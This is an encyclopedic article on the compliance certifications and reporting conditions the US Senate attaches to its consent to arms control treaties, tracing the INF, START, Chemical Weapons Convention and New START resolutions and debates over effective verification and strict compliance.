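# Compliance certifications and reports as conditions of US Senate consent to arms control treaties

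## Conditions the Senate attaches to treaties and the duties they create

In an arms control treaty, states agree to limit, reduce or give up certain weapons. A US president can negotiate and sign such a treaty, but Article II of the Constitution requires the Senate's "Advice and Consent", with two-thirds of the senators present concurring, before the president can commit the country to it. Since the late 1980s the Senate has attached terms to its consent to the major arms control treaties. Many concern compliance. They may require the president to certify that the United States can monitor the other side, report each year on whether the other side is keeping the treaty, and go back to the Senate if it is not.

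The Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) traces conditional consent to 1795, when the Senate accepted a commercial treaty with Great Britain but insisted on suspending part of one article. For four decades after the Second World War, however, the Senate approved most arms control treaties without formal conditions, according to the Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001). Then, in 1985, the Reagan administration announced that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed more development of missile defenses than many senators thought they had agreed to. When the Senate approved the next major arms control treaty, on intermediate-range missiles, it added a condition holding the executive to the meaning both branches had shared at the time of consent. The Senate has normally attached lists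 of conditions to arms control treaties since then.

### From signature to ratification

After a treaty is signed, the secretary of state submits it to the president, who sends it to the Senate with a message and an analysis of the text. Every treaty goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which usually holds hearings. If the committee favors the treaty, it reports the treaty to the full Senate with a draft resolution of ratification, the text in which the Senate gives its consent and states the terms. The Senate has no deadline to act, and treaties, unlike bills, survive the end of a Congress. The Chemical Weapons Convention reached the Senate in November 1993 but did not come to a vote until April 1997.

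The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes the floor procedure. Senators first take up the treaty and can propose changes to its wording, though they frequently agree to skip this stage. They give consent by voting on a resolution of ratification, not on the treaty text. The resolution's core is one sentence of advice and consent to the named treaty, followed by any terms. Adding a term takes a simple majority, but the final vote takes two-thirds. With all 100 senators voting, 51 can add a condition and 34 can defeat the treaty, so supporters have good reason to write conditions that wavering senators want.

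The president ratifies a treaty by signing an instrument of ratification after the Senate has consented, although news reports often say that the Senate ratifies it. A president who ratifies accepts the Senate's terms. A president who finds them unacceptable can decline to ratify, send the treaty back to the Senate or reopen talks with the other parties. A treaty between two states usually enters into force when they exchange their instruments, and a treaty among many states when enough of them have deposited theirs. US consent alone may therefore not bring a treaty into force. The Senate approved START II, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, in January 1996. The Russian parliament did not approve it until April 2000, and the treaty never entered into force, as a Reuters report in The Moscow Times (2010) noted.

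### Whom each term binds

An amendment changes the treaty's text for every party, so every party must agree to it. A reservation changes US obligations under the treaty but not its text, and in a two-party treaty the other side must accept it. An understanding states how the United States interprets a provision, without changing anyone's obligations. A declaration states the Senate's opinion or expectation and lacks the binding language of a condition. A condition, in the narrow sense, binds only the president and governs what the executive branch does at home while carrying out the treaty.

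Senators and lawyers use "condition" more loosely than this, sometimes for all five, and the confusion once worried the Foreign Relations Committee. During its 1979 hearings on SALT II, a treaty on US and Soviet strategic arms, the former Yale law dean Eugene Rostow testified that a reservation had the same effect as "a letter from my mother." The committee responded by sorting its terms according to whether the Soviet Union had to hear of them, had to agree to them, or neither. It also obtained a written assurance from Secretary of State Cyrus Vance that all of them would bind the president equally. The Senate never voted on SALT II, but it kept the concern for labels. Its 1991 resolution on conventional forces in Europe and its 2010 resolution on New START both state that the conditions are binding on the executive and that the declarations express the Senate's intent. (What happens to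 a president who ignores a binding condition is a separate matter.)

### Six treaties and their terms

Most of the history of compliance conditions comes from three treaties. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from producing, flight-testing or possessing ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviets had to destroy 1,752 missiles and the Americans 867, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies INF; Dole and Byrd to Fly to Moscow*.

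The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bars its members from developing, producing, transferring, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. Members must also destroy their production facilities and accept controls on the key chemical ingredients.

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each and gave them seven years to reach that level. The Christian Science Monitor's *Six big achievements of a surprisingly 'do something' Congress* reported that the treaty also allowed US inspections of Russian nuclear weapons sites to resume.

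The table lists three other agreements on strategic nuclear arms: START I (1991), START II (1993) and the Moscow Treaty (2002). The Moscow Treaty limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads by 2012.

| Treaty | Senate consent | Vote | Conditions | Declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 27 May 1988 | 93–5 | 3 | 2, plus 3 "declarations and understandings" |
| START I | 1 October 1992 | 93–6 | 8 | 6 |
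| START II | 26 January 1996 | 87–4 | 8 | 12 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 24 April 1997 | 74–26 | 28 | none |
| Moscow Treaty | 6 March 2003 | 95–0 | 2 | 6 |
| New START | 22 December 2010 | 71–26 | 14 | 12, plus 3 understandings |

Published counts of conditions and declarations sometimes differ. Woolf's *Arms Control Ratification* (2015), written for the Congressional Research Service, lists six conditions and seven declarations for START II. These numbers match the committee's draft in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-10*, but the resolution the Senate adopted the following month had eight conditions and twelve declarations. For START I, Woolf counts four declarations, while the Congressional Research Service's 2001 study counts six. For the Moscow Treaty, the office of Senator Richard Lugar, then the committee's chairman, listed two conditions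 and six declarations in a press release reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Senate Foreign Relations Committee Approves Moscow Treaty, February 5*. Arms Control Today's *Senate Endorses Nuclear Reductions Treaty; Duma Delays* reports eight declarations, the sum of Lugar's two figures.

Of the six treaties, the two with the narrowest support, the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START, carry the most conditions, and the one that nobody opposed carries the fewest. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, though. Only four senators voted against START II, but its resolution still included twenty terms, partly because senators used it to argue about missile defense.

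### What the president has to do, and when

The New START resolution is the fullest example of such conditions, and *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), in the Congressional Record, prints it in full. Some conditions require the president to certify, or formally state to the Senate, that a fact, a capability or an intention holds. Others require a report, often with its contents prescribed item by item. Others require the president to notify named committees of a development, or to consult senators, which implies hearing their views before or while deciding. The Senate also "expects" at least four briefings a year on compliance and two on missile defense, but this expectation appears in the declarations, so an administration that skipped a briefing would not breach a condition.

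Some duties fall due before the treaty takes effect. The Senate has the most leverage at this stage, because a president who wants the treaty must first submit the required certification or report. Six of the fourteen conditions in the New START resolution require a certification before the treaty enters into force, including Condition 11, on modernizing US nuclear forces. A seventh requires a report on conventionally armed long-range weapons. The INF resolution likewise required President Reagan to certify, before exchanging instruments of ratification, that Washington and Moscow shared a specified understanding about the production of certain missiles outside the treaty's limits.

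Other conditions require annual reports. Under condition 10, the president must send two committees a report "not later than January 31 of each year," beginning in 2012. Another annual report, required until there is an agreement or the treaty ends, covers efforts to negotiate with Russia over tactical (shorter-range) nuclear weapons. Both conditions on the Moscow Treaty also required annual reports, one on how US aid for securing and destroying Russian weapons could help Russia carry out the treaty, and the other on the treaty's implementation. The Senate occasionally requires a single report by a fixed date instead. For START I, the president had 180 days from the Senate's consent to report on compliance with a set of earlier treaties.

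The remaining duties apply only if a particular event occurs. Seven of the fourteen conditions on New START contain such a duty. Under condition 4, if the president determines that Russia intends to break out of the treaty's limits (exceed them rapidly), "the President shall immediately inform the Committees on Foreign Relations and Armed Services." Another condition requires the president to consult the Foreign Relations Committee's chairman and senior minority member at least 15 days before the treaty's joint commission meets on certain proposals, so that senators can say whether a proposal amounts to an amendment that needs their consent. A third gives the president 60 days to report to Congress if lawmakers appropriate less for the nuclear arsenal than the administration's ten-year plan requires.

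When a low appropriation is the trigger, nobody can dispute that the deadline has begun to run, because the appropriation is public. Condition 4 instead depends on the president's own finding about Russian intentions, made after consultation with the director of national intelligence. The duty to inform does not arise until the president makes that finding, however alarming a senator may find the intelligence.

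A single condition can require certifications at different times. The New START condition on monitoring requires one before the treaty enters into force and another every year afterward. Each certification after the first must come with a report on how the government will use its intelligence resources.

### Why senators ask and presidents agree

The most obvious reason for the Senate to require reports is to get information. It can quickly lose track of a treaty after consenting to it. In 2001 the Congressional Research Service found that the Senate did not receive the ratification document the president signed, did not see the conditions other parties had attached, and did not always learn when a treaty had entered into force or changed. Committees can hold hearings and investigate, but they have to know what to ask. A reporting condition makes the executive responsible for providing information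 and gives the committee a date on which to expect it.

Senators also use conditions as leverage, which the two-thirds rule gives them. A president with a simple majority still has to win another dozen or so votes, and the senators who hold them can demand conditions in return. In 1988, *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, described conditions as a "price." The conditions need not have much to do with the treaty under consideration. In 1997, the Senate considered an update to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe and barred the president from completing ratification until he certified that he would submit a separate agreement specifying which states had inherited the Soviet Union's place in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Some senators wanted that agreement submitted so they could defeat it. The Clinton administration and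 many Democrats objected that the condition did not belong in the resolution, but they lacked the votes to remove it.

Conditions also give senators political cover. A senator who doubts a treaty, or whose voters do, finds it easier to vote yes after winning a concession on the point of doubt. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee sent New START to the floor with ten conditions (*Senate Executive Report 111-6*), and the adopted text had fourteen. Senator Johnny Isakson, a Georgia Republican, thanked the committee's leaders for amendments to the resolution that dealt with missile defense and modernization, "the two contentious points" (Congressional Record, 2010). Senator Bob Corker of Tennessee had proposed an amendment adding a condition on missile defense, which the Congressional Record for 21 December lists as pending. Both men voted yes on 22 December. With 97 senators voting, the treaty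 needed 65 votes and got 71, so a handful of such decisions mattered. The conditions did not satisfy Senator Mike Enzi of Wyoming, who complained that his side should have been free to amend the treaty itself and voted no.

Conditions appeal to presidents mainly because they leave the deal with the other country unchanged. Changing the treaty's text requires new negotiations, which the other country might refuse, while a duty to certify or report doesn't need its agreement. Woolf finds that none of the conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention or the three START treaties changed the parties' obligations. Boris Gryzlov, speaker of the lower house of the Russian parliament, drew a similar distinction after the New START vote, when he raised the possibility of ratification if the Senate's conditions did "not touch the core text of the treaty," as The Moscow Times reported.

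Accepting a few conditions can also protect a treaty from more damaging changes. In 2003 the Bush White House agreed to support the committee's conditions on the Moscow Treaty, and in return Senator Joe Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, promised to oppose further changes on the floor. He kept his promise, and the Senate defeated the proposed amendments, one of them by only 50 votes to 45, according to Arms Control Today.

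These conditions can burden presidents. One START I condition required the president to approach the other parties to seek a way of monitoring warhead stockpiles and the sites able to make bomb material. The Senate Armed Services Committee feared that this would slow the START II talks and asked, unsuccessfully, for the condition to be dropped or made nonbinding. Reagan wrote to the Senate in June 1988 that the INF condition on treaty interpretation caused him "serious concern" (Reagan Library, 1988). He completed the ratification anyway, and the next two administrations accepted the principle he had protested.

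## Certifications required before a treaty takes effect

How much a certification burdens a president depends on what the president has to certify. A senator who distrusts a treaty partner might want the president to certify that the treaty does not limit US missile defenses, that the president will request money for nuclear weapons plants, that US satellites and inspectors can detect cheating, or that the partner is not already cheating. All four requirements can begin with "the President shall certify" and delay ratification until the president signs the certification, but they differ in who can make the certified statement true.

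A president can certify what a treaty means by relying on the government's own lawyers, and can make a certification of US intentions true by adopting the policy it describes, though that policy may be unwelcome. The 1997 condition about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required President Clinton to certify only that he intended to submit a certain agreement to the Senate, and his administration still objected.

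Certifying what US monitoring can do takes judgement. No foreign government can stop the president from certifying it, but US intelligence agencies may lack confidence in their own coverage, and a president who certifies against their advice takes a risk.

Certifying what another state does is harder still. Even when the fact is public, such as whether a foreign parliament has approved a treaty, that state can block US ratification by doing nothing. If the fact is hidden, such as whether a state keeps a secret stockpile, the certification depends on an intelligence estimate, which may never be firm enough to support certification even if the state is behaving well.

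The categories overlap in one case, when the Senate wants the president to certify that the other party shares a US interpretation of the treaty. This certification concerns the treaty's meaning, but it depends on the other party confirming its view.

### The INF resolution and the tests the Senate rejected

The INF resolution of May 1988 had three conditions, two of which overlapped in this way. One required Reagan, before ratification, to obtain Soviet agreement that certain side agreements on the treaty's definitions and meanings had the same force as the treaty. Another required certification of a shared understanding about the production of ground-launched ballistic missiles. The remaining condition dealt with treaty interpretation.

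As the Congressional Research Service describes them, none of the three terms required an annual report on Soviet compliance or a certification that the United States could monitor the treaty. The resolution's other five terms were declarations and understandings, three of which concerned human rights.

The Soviet Union could in theory have blocked ratification by refusing to confirm the American reading. The risk was small because the Soviet government only had to state its view of a treaty it had already signed. The two governments exchanged instruments of ratification in Moscow on 1 June, five days after the Senate vote, as Reagan noted in the letter at the Reagan Library.

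Some Republican senators wanted much stricter conditions. Steve Symms of Idaho proposed postponing the treaty's implementation until the president certified that the Soviet Union was complying with older agreements. The Senate arranged to vote on his amendment in five parts, according to its printed order of business (U.S. Senate, 1988). One part concerned the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. On 20 May Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, moved to table that part, which would kill it without a direct vote on its merits. The Senate agreed by 87 to 10, according to the congressional roll-call database Voteview (1988).

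Other proposals also failed. On the last day of debate, Larry Pressler of South Dakota tried to require Reagan to certify at the Moscow summit whether the Soviets were meeting their human rights obligations, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Senate Approves Major Arms Treaty in Time for Opening of Moscow Summit* (1988). The table lists seven of the rejected certifications. In each case, the larger number is the vote to reject.

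| What the president would have had to certify | Sponsor | Vote | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet compliance with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Symms | 85–11 | Voteview |
| Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban | Symms | 87–10 | Voteview |
| Soviet compliance with treaties banning biological and chemical warfare | Symms | 86–11 | Voteview |
| Soviet compliance with SALT II | Symms | 89–8 | Voteview |
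| The accuracy of Soviet reports on SS-20 missiles | Helms | 81–13 | Voteview |
| NATO supplies sufficient for 15 days of conventional defense | Humphrey | 73–8 | Voteview |
| Whether the Soviets were meeting human rights obligations | Pressler | 86–10 | Los Angeles Times |

Symms's idea had some logic. A new agreement was worth less if Moscow was breaking its existing ones, and the United States could still withhold ratification. The Senate expressed the same suspicion in its 1996 resolution on START II, which referred to a "clear past pattern of Soviet noncompliance with arms control agreements." But the more firmly senators believed in that pattern, the surer they could be that no president could honestly certify Soviet compliance. Reagan could not have met the test by any decision of his own, so a vote for the amendment was in practice a vote to shelve the treaty. The part on SALT II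 was even stranger because the United States had never ratified that treaty.

Of the seven proposals, the one by Jesse Helms of North Carolina won the most votes and had the closest connection to the treaty. It would have barred Reagan from exchanging instruments of ratification until he certified that the Soviet declaration of SS-20 numbers was accurate. The SS-20 was one of the missiles the Soviets had to destroy, and if Moscow had understated how many it had, it could keep the undeclared ones. A president can say that a declared number agrees with what US intelligence has seen, but certifying that the number is accurate also requires ruling out missiles it has not seen.

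The proposal on NATO supplies, from Gordon Humphrey of New Hampshire, depended on the supplies of NATO's European members as well as the president's own decisions, though not on Soviet conduct. Humphrey also wanted to bar enforcement of the INF Treaty until both countries had ratified a treaty cutting strategic nuclear arms. The Senate tabled that proposal by 81 to 5, according to Voteview. START I, the first treaty that would have qualified, did not enter into force until December 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

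Over two weeks the Senate rejected 15 Republican amendments. The Los Angeles Times called them "relatively minor," which hardly describes Symms's. Another Los Angeles Times article, *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*, said that Helms had led efforts to attach "killer amendments," a phrase that came up again in 1997. It means changes that would defeat a treaty without requiring anyone to vote against it. Symms, Helms and Humphrey voted against the treaty in the end, but Pressler did not.

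Reagan was due to meet Mikhail Gorbachev in Moscow on 29 May, and the majority leader, Robert Byrd, warned Republicans that more "Mickey Mouse amendments" would leave the president without a treaty at the summit. Even a modest certification requirement would have had the same effect if the intelligence agencies had needed a month to prepare a favorable answer.

### When a president is willing to wait

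Sometimes the president wants ratification to wait until a foreign government acts, because he or she would rather have no treaty than one without that action. A condition that makes ratification depend on a foreign government is therefore not always meant to sabotage the treaty.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration decided in 1982 that the treaty needed stronger verification, but the Soviet Union wanted ratification first and talks on verification afterward. In 1987 Reagan asked the Senate to consider the treaty, along with a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, on the condition that he would not ratify either until the two governments had negotiated new verification protocols and the Senate had approved them.

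The Foreign Relations Committee's version, reported that February, would have barred ratification until the president certified that the Soviet Union had concluded specified additional agreements. This too would have made ratification depend on Soviet action. The administration did not support the committee's recommendations, some senators did not want to consider the same treaty twice, and the full Senate never voted on the text. The two countries signed the protocols in June 1990, and the Senate approved them and the underlying treaties that September. The United States had observed the 150-kiloton limit in the meantime, so it could wait for better verification.

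Congress tried something similar with START II, but by statute rather than a condition. Starting in fiscal year 1998, it barred spending on retiring or dismantling nuclear weapons that START I allowed but START II would have eliminated. The ban was to last until START II entered into force. According to the Congressional Research Service, many in Congress and the Clinton administration thought this would encourage Russia to approve the treaty. But Congress had tied American reductions to an event that Russia could postpone indefinitely, and START II never took effect.

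Such a requirement can also reach well beyond the subject of the treaty. In January 1988 the Heritage Foundation gave the example of language barring the president from ratifying the INF Treaty until the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan. It acknowledged that a condition needs some plausible relation to the treaty's adoption or implementation, so the Senate could not make ratification depend on the president's building a bridge across the Potomac. That rule would probably not have excluded the failed proposals of 1988, because even human rights had some connection to whether the Soviet Union kept its word.

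### The Chemical Weapons Convention and the five struck conditions

The Chemical Weapons Convention was due to enter into force on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States joined. The Senate consented on 24 April. For the United States to be an original party, Clinton had five days to meet every condition that applied before he deposited the instrument of ratification. He sent Congress the necessary certifications on 25 April, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*.

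Most of the certifications were within the President's power to make. He had to certify that nothing in the Chemical Weapons Convention obliged the United States to weaken its export controls, and that members kept the right to restrict trade in chemicals for reasons of foreign policy or national security. Other certifications committed the government not to pay into a voluntary fund for helping members defend themselves against chemical attack, and not to let samples that inspectors collected on American soil go to foreign laboratories for analysis.

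A president's certification of how the United States interprets a treaty does not bind other countries, so it can leave disputes over the treaty's meaning unresolved. One of the Senate's conditions for the convention required the president to certify that the United States could still use riot control agents, such as tear gas, in various peacekeeping operations, even against combatants. The convention forbids using these agents "as a method of warfare." The Arms Control Association called the matter a gray area and noted that other members might question whether the condition was consistent with the treaty.

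Clinton also had to certify that the convention's limits on the most dangerous chemicals were not significantly harming the legitimate business of US chemical, biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms. This required judgement, but it was easy at first because the United States had not yet joined the convention. The certification was due again every January.

One condition did depend on foreign governments. The Australia Group is an informal forum whose members coordinate their export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. It then had 30 members, including the United States. The resolution text published by the U.S. Senate (1997) required the president to certify that each member had officially stated, "at the highest diplomatic levels," that the group's controls were compatible with the convention and that it would maintain them in future. The statement had to come from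 senior officials with the power to speak for their governments, so a message from an embassy in Washington did not count.

Any of the 29 other governments could have delayed US ratification by not responding. None did, and since Clinton certified the day after the vote, his administration must have collected the assurances beforehand. The demand was manageable because these governments already belonged to a group that ran such controls and only had to give an assurance. Clinton certified only that the assurances had arrived, which his officials could check in their files, and not that the governments would keep their promises.

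The Senate set a less strict condition on another matter outside the president's control. It wanted the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the convention, to have an independent oversight office. Clinton had 240 days after ratification to certify that the office existed. Without the certification, the United States would withhold half of its regular contribution to the organization, though not during the first year. This approach let the Senate press for foreign or international action without making US participation in the convention depend on the outcome.

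None of the 28 adopted conditions required the president to certify that the United States could monitor the convention. Such a certification would have been difficult to make honestly, because the intelligence agencies had little confidence that they could detect violations. The Senate noted this in condition 10 and responded by asking for regular briefings and annual reports.

The resolution came to the floor with 33 conditions, five of which were later removed. The Arms Control Association wrote that the treaty's supporters and opponents agreed to eliminate them. But the Congressional Research Service reports that the Senate struck them by roll-call votes during the debate, which suggests that the opponents did not give them up willingly.

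The Association called these five conditions "killer" conditions because they would have prevented the president from ratifying. In April 1997, any condition that took more than five days to meet could have that effect. A requirement to certify effective verification before ratification would have been hard to meet because of the intelligence community's doubts, and a requirement that Russia act first would have been at least as hard. Russia had not yet ratified the convention, and senators were already worried about the price it might ask for doing so. Condition 14 required the US government to refuse if Russia made its ratification depend on American guarantees to pay for destroying Russian chemical weapons. Making US ratification wait for Russia's would have strengthened Russia's bargaining position.

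There is nevertheless a serious argument for such tests. In Condition 10, the Senate declared that the convention serves US interests "only if all State Parties are in strict compliance" with it. A senator who takes that literally has reason to ask for evidence of compliance before the United States joins. After joining, the country has accepted the inspections and the costs and given up the simplest form of pressure, which is to stay out. The Senate can learn from annual reports that another member is cheating, but only after the United States is bound.

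The argument works better for a treaty between two states. If Reagan had withheld the US instrument of ratification in 1988, the INF Treaty would not have taken effect for either side, and Moscow would have had to consider what ratification was worth to it. By 1997, enough other countries had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention for it to take effect without the United States. Staying out would not have made any suspected violator easier to inspect, and it would have left the United States without a vote in the organization that handled violations. Opponents could reply that they preferred this to belonging to a treaty that others broke. A senator who held that view could reasonably accept that ratification would fail if the president could not certify.

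### New START's monitoring certification

In 2010 the Senate made a treaty conditional on a certification about monitoring. John Kerry, the Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, circulated a discussion draft to its members on 3 September, according to Arms Control Wonk (2010). The committee was due to vote on 16 September.

Republicans quickly criticized the draft. Lugar, by then the leading Republican supporter of New START, prepared a substitute, hoping to win more of their votes, according to the Ploughshares Fund's *Draft Resolutions on New START Circulate Before Next Week's Committee Vote* (2010). His text required the president to certify, before the treaty entered into force, that the United States could monitor Russian compliance, as the Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Approves New START* reported. It also called for immediate consultations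 with the committee if Russia broke out of the treaty's limits.

Condition 2 requires the president to certify, before the treaty takes effect and every year afterward, that US national technical means and the treaty's own verification measures are together enough to ensure "effective monitoring of Russian compliance" and "timely warning of any Russian preparation to break out" of the limits on deployed weapons. National technical means are satellites and other monitoring tools under American control. The sentence setting out this requirement is the same in the version the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved and in the adopted resolution in the Congressional Record.

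Under the adopted text, the treaty could not take effect until the president signed the certification. If the Senate had asked for the certification afterward, a president who found that he could not certify would have been in difficulty with the Senate, but the treaty would already have bound the United States. He would have had to look for better monitoring, negotiate with Russia or consider withdrawal.

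A later deadline would have given the government some experience of how the treaty's verification measures worked in practice before it had to certify. An earlier certification has to rest on a prediction of how well those measures will perform. The yearly renewal partly makes up for this, since each new certification can take account of what inspectors and analysts have learned.

The breakout clause also made the statement more demanding. Monitoring compliance means checking whether Russia is within the limits today, but a state can prepare to exceed a limit while still observing it, for instance by readying extra warheads without yet deploying them. To certify timely warning, the president has to be confident that US agencies would notice such preparations in time to react.

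Lugar's part in 2010 was more consistent than it may look with his record in 1988, when he moved to table Symms's proposals one after another. Symms had wanted Reagan to certify Soviet behavior, whereas Lugar's text required Obama to certify American monitoring, which Obama's own agencies could assess whatever Russia did.

### What Obama certified

Barack Obama sent the Senate six certifications on 2 February 2011, six weeks after its vote on the New START Treaty. The White House's *Message from the President on the New START Treaty* gives them in full. Four concern American policy, one the treaty's meaning and one monitoring, but none certifies Russian conduct.

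Obama certified that he intended to modernize or replace all three parts of the strategic nuclear force: bombers with their cruise missiles, land-based missiles, and submarines with their missiles. He also said he intended to maintain the industry that makes the rocket motors. A separate certification covered two planned buildings for nuclear weapons work, one for chemistry and metallurgy research and one for processing uranium. He intended to speed up their design "to the extent possible" and then request full funding. He could promise only to request the money because Congress decides how much to provide.

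The certification on tactical nuclear weapons was also carefully worded. The Senate wanted talks with Russia on the gap between the two countries' stockpiles, which favored Russia. Obama certified that the United States would "seek to initiate" negotiations within a year of the treaty's entry into force, after consulting its NATO allies. He added that the negotiations would not cover missile defenses. The United States could seek negotiations even if Russia refused to take part. If Obama had been required to certify that talks had begun, Russia could have prevented the treaty from taking effect by declining to attend.

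Obama came closest to making a statement about Russia when he addressed missile defense. He certified that it was US policy to continue developing and deploying defenses against countries such as North Korea and Iran, and to improve them in both number and quality. Senators were concerned that Russia might cite these defenses as a reason to exercise its right to withdraw from New START. Obama wrote that the United States could not "circumscribe the sovereign rights of the Russian Federation" on this point. He said only that the United States believed its defenses gave Russia no grounds for leaving, and did not certify what Russia would do.

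The certification on the treaty's meaning also concerned missile defense. New START provides for exchanges of telemetric information, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. Obama certified that the treaty would never require the United States to give Russia such data from the launch of a missile defense interceptor. Nor would it require data from certain satellite launches or from launches of targets for missile defense tests, even when the rocket's first stage came from an existing long-range missile. The government could establish this by reading the treaty and its annexes.

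The remaining certification, on monitoring, is a single sentence that repeats condition 2 almost word for word. It does not describe which Russian activities the United States could monitor well and which it could not. Condition 2 did not require that account with the first certification, the only one that could keep the treaty from taking effect, though it requires a report with every later one. Neither the certification nor the operative sentence of condition 2 specifies how much monitoring counts as "effective," which in arms control usually means catching a militarily significant violation early enough to respond.

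## The standards of effective verification, military significance and strict compliance

The usual definition of effective verification comes from Paul Nitze, a veteran US arms negotiator who testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee about the INF Treaty. He said that if the Soviet Union exceeded the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way," the United States had to be able to detect the violation in time to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation." The committee's *The New START Treaty* (2010) relied on his wording 22 years later.

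Under Nitze's definition, a treaty can be verifiable even if the United States misses a small violation. How early the United States has to detect a large one depends partly on its own forces. A country that can quickly load spare warheads onto its missiles needs less warning than one that would have to build new missiles, so the same satellites and inspectors might be adequate for the first country but not the second.

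The physicist David Hafemeister (2005) records in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that Secretary of State James Baker repeated this definition at the 1992 hearings on START I and added that verification should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations that do not present immediate risk" to US security. Small violations can add up, and a government that gets away with them may try larger ones. Baker's wording does not specify how many violations make a pattern.

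The Senate has also used a much stricter standard. The Senate's Condition 10 on the Chemical Weapons Convention treats the convention as worthwhile only if every member complies strictly, with compliance "measured by performance and not by efforts, intentions, or commitments to comply." A member that misses a deadline for destroying its stockpile because it has run out of money therefore fails the standard, even if it is sincerely trying to comply. Declaration 6 on New START, printed in the Congressional Record, applies the same standard to Russia in slightly softer terms. Under the declaration, the treaty remains in US interests "only to the extent that" Russia is in strict compliance, which suggests that a partial lapse would reduce the treaty's value without ending it.

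Effective verification depends on what the United States can detect and how it can respond, while strict compliance depends on what the other country does. In the early years of the INF Treaty, for example, two Soviet SS-12 missiles turned up at a base from which the Soviets should already have removed them. Two missiles out of more than 1,800 made no military difference, so they did not show that verification was ineffective, but their presence was still a failure of strict compliance. A country may also comply strictly with a treaty that the United States has no good way of monitoring.

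The Senate has often put both ideas in the same resolution. The New START resolution contains both declaration 6 and the monitoring certification. The chemical weapons resolution is strict, but it requires the president's annual report to assess the "military significance and broader security risks" of each problem. Under its condition 13, most kinds of violation trigger further duties only if they threaten US national security. Senators were willing to declare every violation unacceptable, but their instructions to the president still distinguished the violations that mattered from those that didn't.

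### How large a violation has to be

Officials have never agreed on what makes a violation militarily significant, as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee acknowledged in its report on START II. Defense Secretary William Perry had told the committee in March 1995 that a violation would need to add warheads "measured in the many hundreds" to have a chance of being militarily significant. START II would have limited each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed warheads, so an extra 500, for instance, would have been about a seventh of 3,500.

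The committee preferred a lower threshold but did not give a number. It worried more about extra missiles and bombers than about extra warheads. It also wrote that "all violations, intentional or otherwise, are significant," which, taken literally, removes the distinction between militarily significant violations and others. It reasoned that the same violation matters more as arsenals shrink. A hundred hidden warheads would be less than 2% of the 6,000 that START I allowed, but more than 6% of New START's 1,550.

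The Pentagon has tended to consider what the extra weapons could accomplish. The Joint Staff repeatedly concluded that uncertainties in monitoring START I posed a risk of low military significance, and the Senate Intelligence Committee noted that this view influenced policy makers. In 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates wrote to the Senate that extra Russian warheads would have "little or no effect" on America's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea and bombers on alert would survive regardless of how many warheads Russia had, and land-based missiles would be only slightly more vulnerable.

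By this reasoning, very few violations of New START could be militarily significant, so it is easy to call the treaty effectively verifiable because the United States has so little to detect. But the treaty was also meant to give military planners reliable information. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded US nuclear forces, told the committee that without the treaty he would have to estimate what Russia had, and might have too few weapons or pay for too many. A hidden violation could cause the same errors even if it left the American deterrent intact.

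A violation can also be large, deliberate and militarily unimportant. The Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow it. Hafemeister calls this a clear-cut violation but says the radar would have been little help in shooting down American missiles. The committee's 2010 report suggests the Soviets were probably trying to avoid the cost of a permitted site. They eventually admitted and corrected the violation.

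### Condition 7 on START I

In 1992 the Senate asked the president to compare the harm from Soviet violations with the benefits of Soviet compliance. Jesse Helms, the Foreign Relations Committee's senior Republican, believed the Soviets would cheat on a massive scale, but others on the committee thought arms control had made the Soviet Union more predictable. The committee's staff wanted the executive branch to study the question now that the Cold War was over.

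Condition 7 of the START I resolution gave the president 180 days to report on five agreements: the SALT I Interim Agreement, SALT II, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile, INF and START treaties. The report had to list the violations and probable violations, as well as the actions that complied, and compare the two lists by military significance. Congress already received a yearly compliance report under a statute, but the committee wanted this one to cover compliance as well as violations. It asked for the numbers of missiles, launchers and silos destroyed, and for the total number of inspections and notifications, including how many had caused difficulties.

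Hafemeister dates the resulting report to March 1993. It had 11 pages on violations, 2.3 on compliance and 1.3 on the comparison. For the INF Treaty, he counted 4 pages on violations, 0.2 on compliance and 0.2 on the comparison. The section on compliance said that the Soviet Union had eliminated all its declared missiles and facilities under strict American verification. It did not mention that these included 1,846 missiles, able to carry 3,154 warheads, and 825 launchers. These figures were easy to find, because the committee had published them in its report on START I. The Los Angeles Times had given a somewhat lower total of 1,752 missiles when the Senate approved the treaty.

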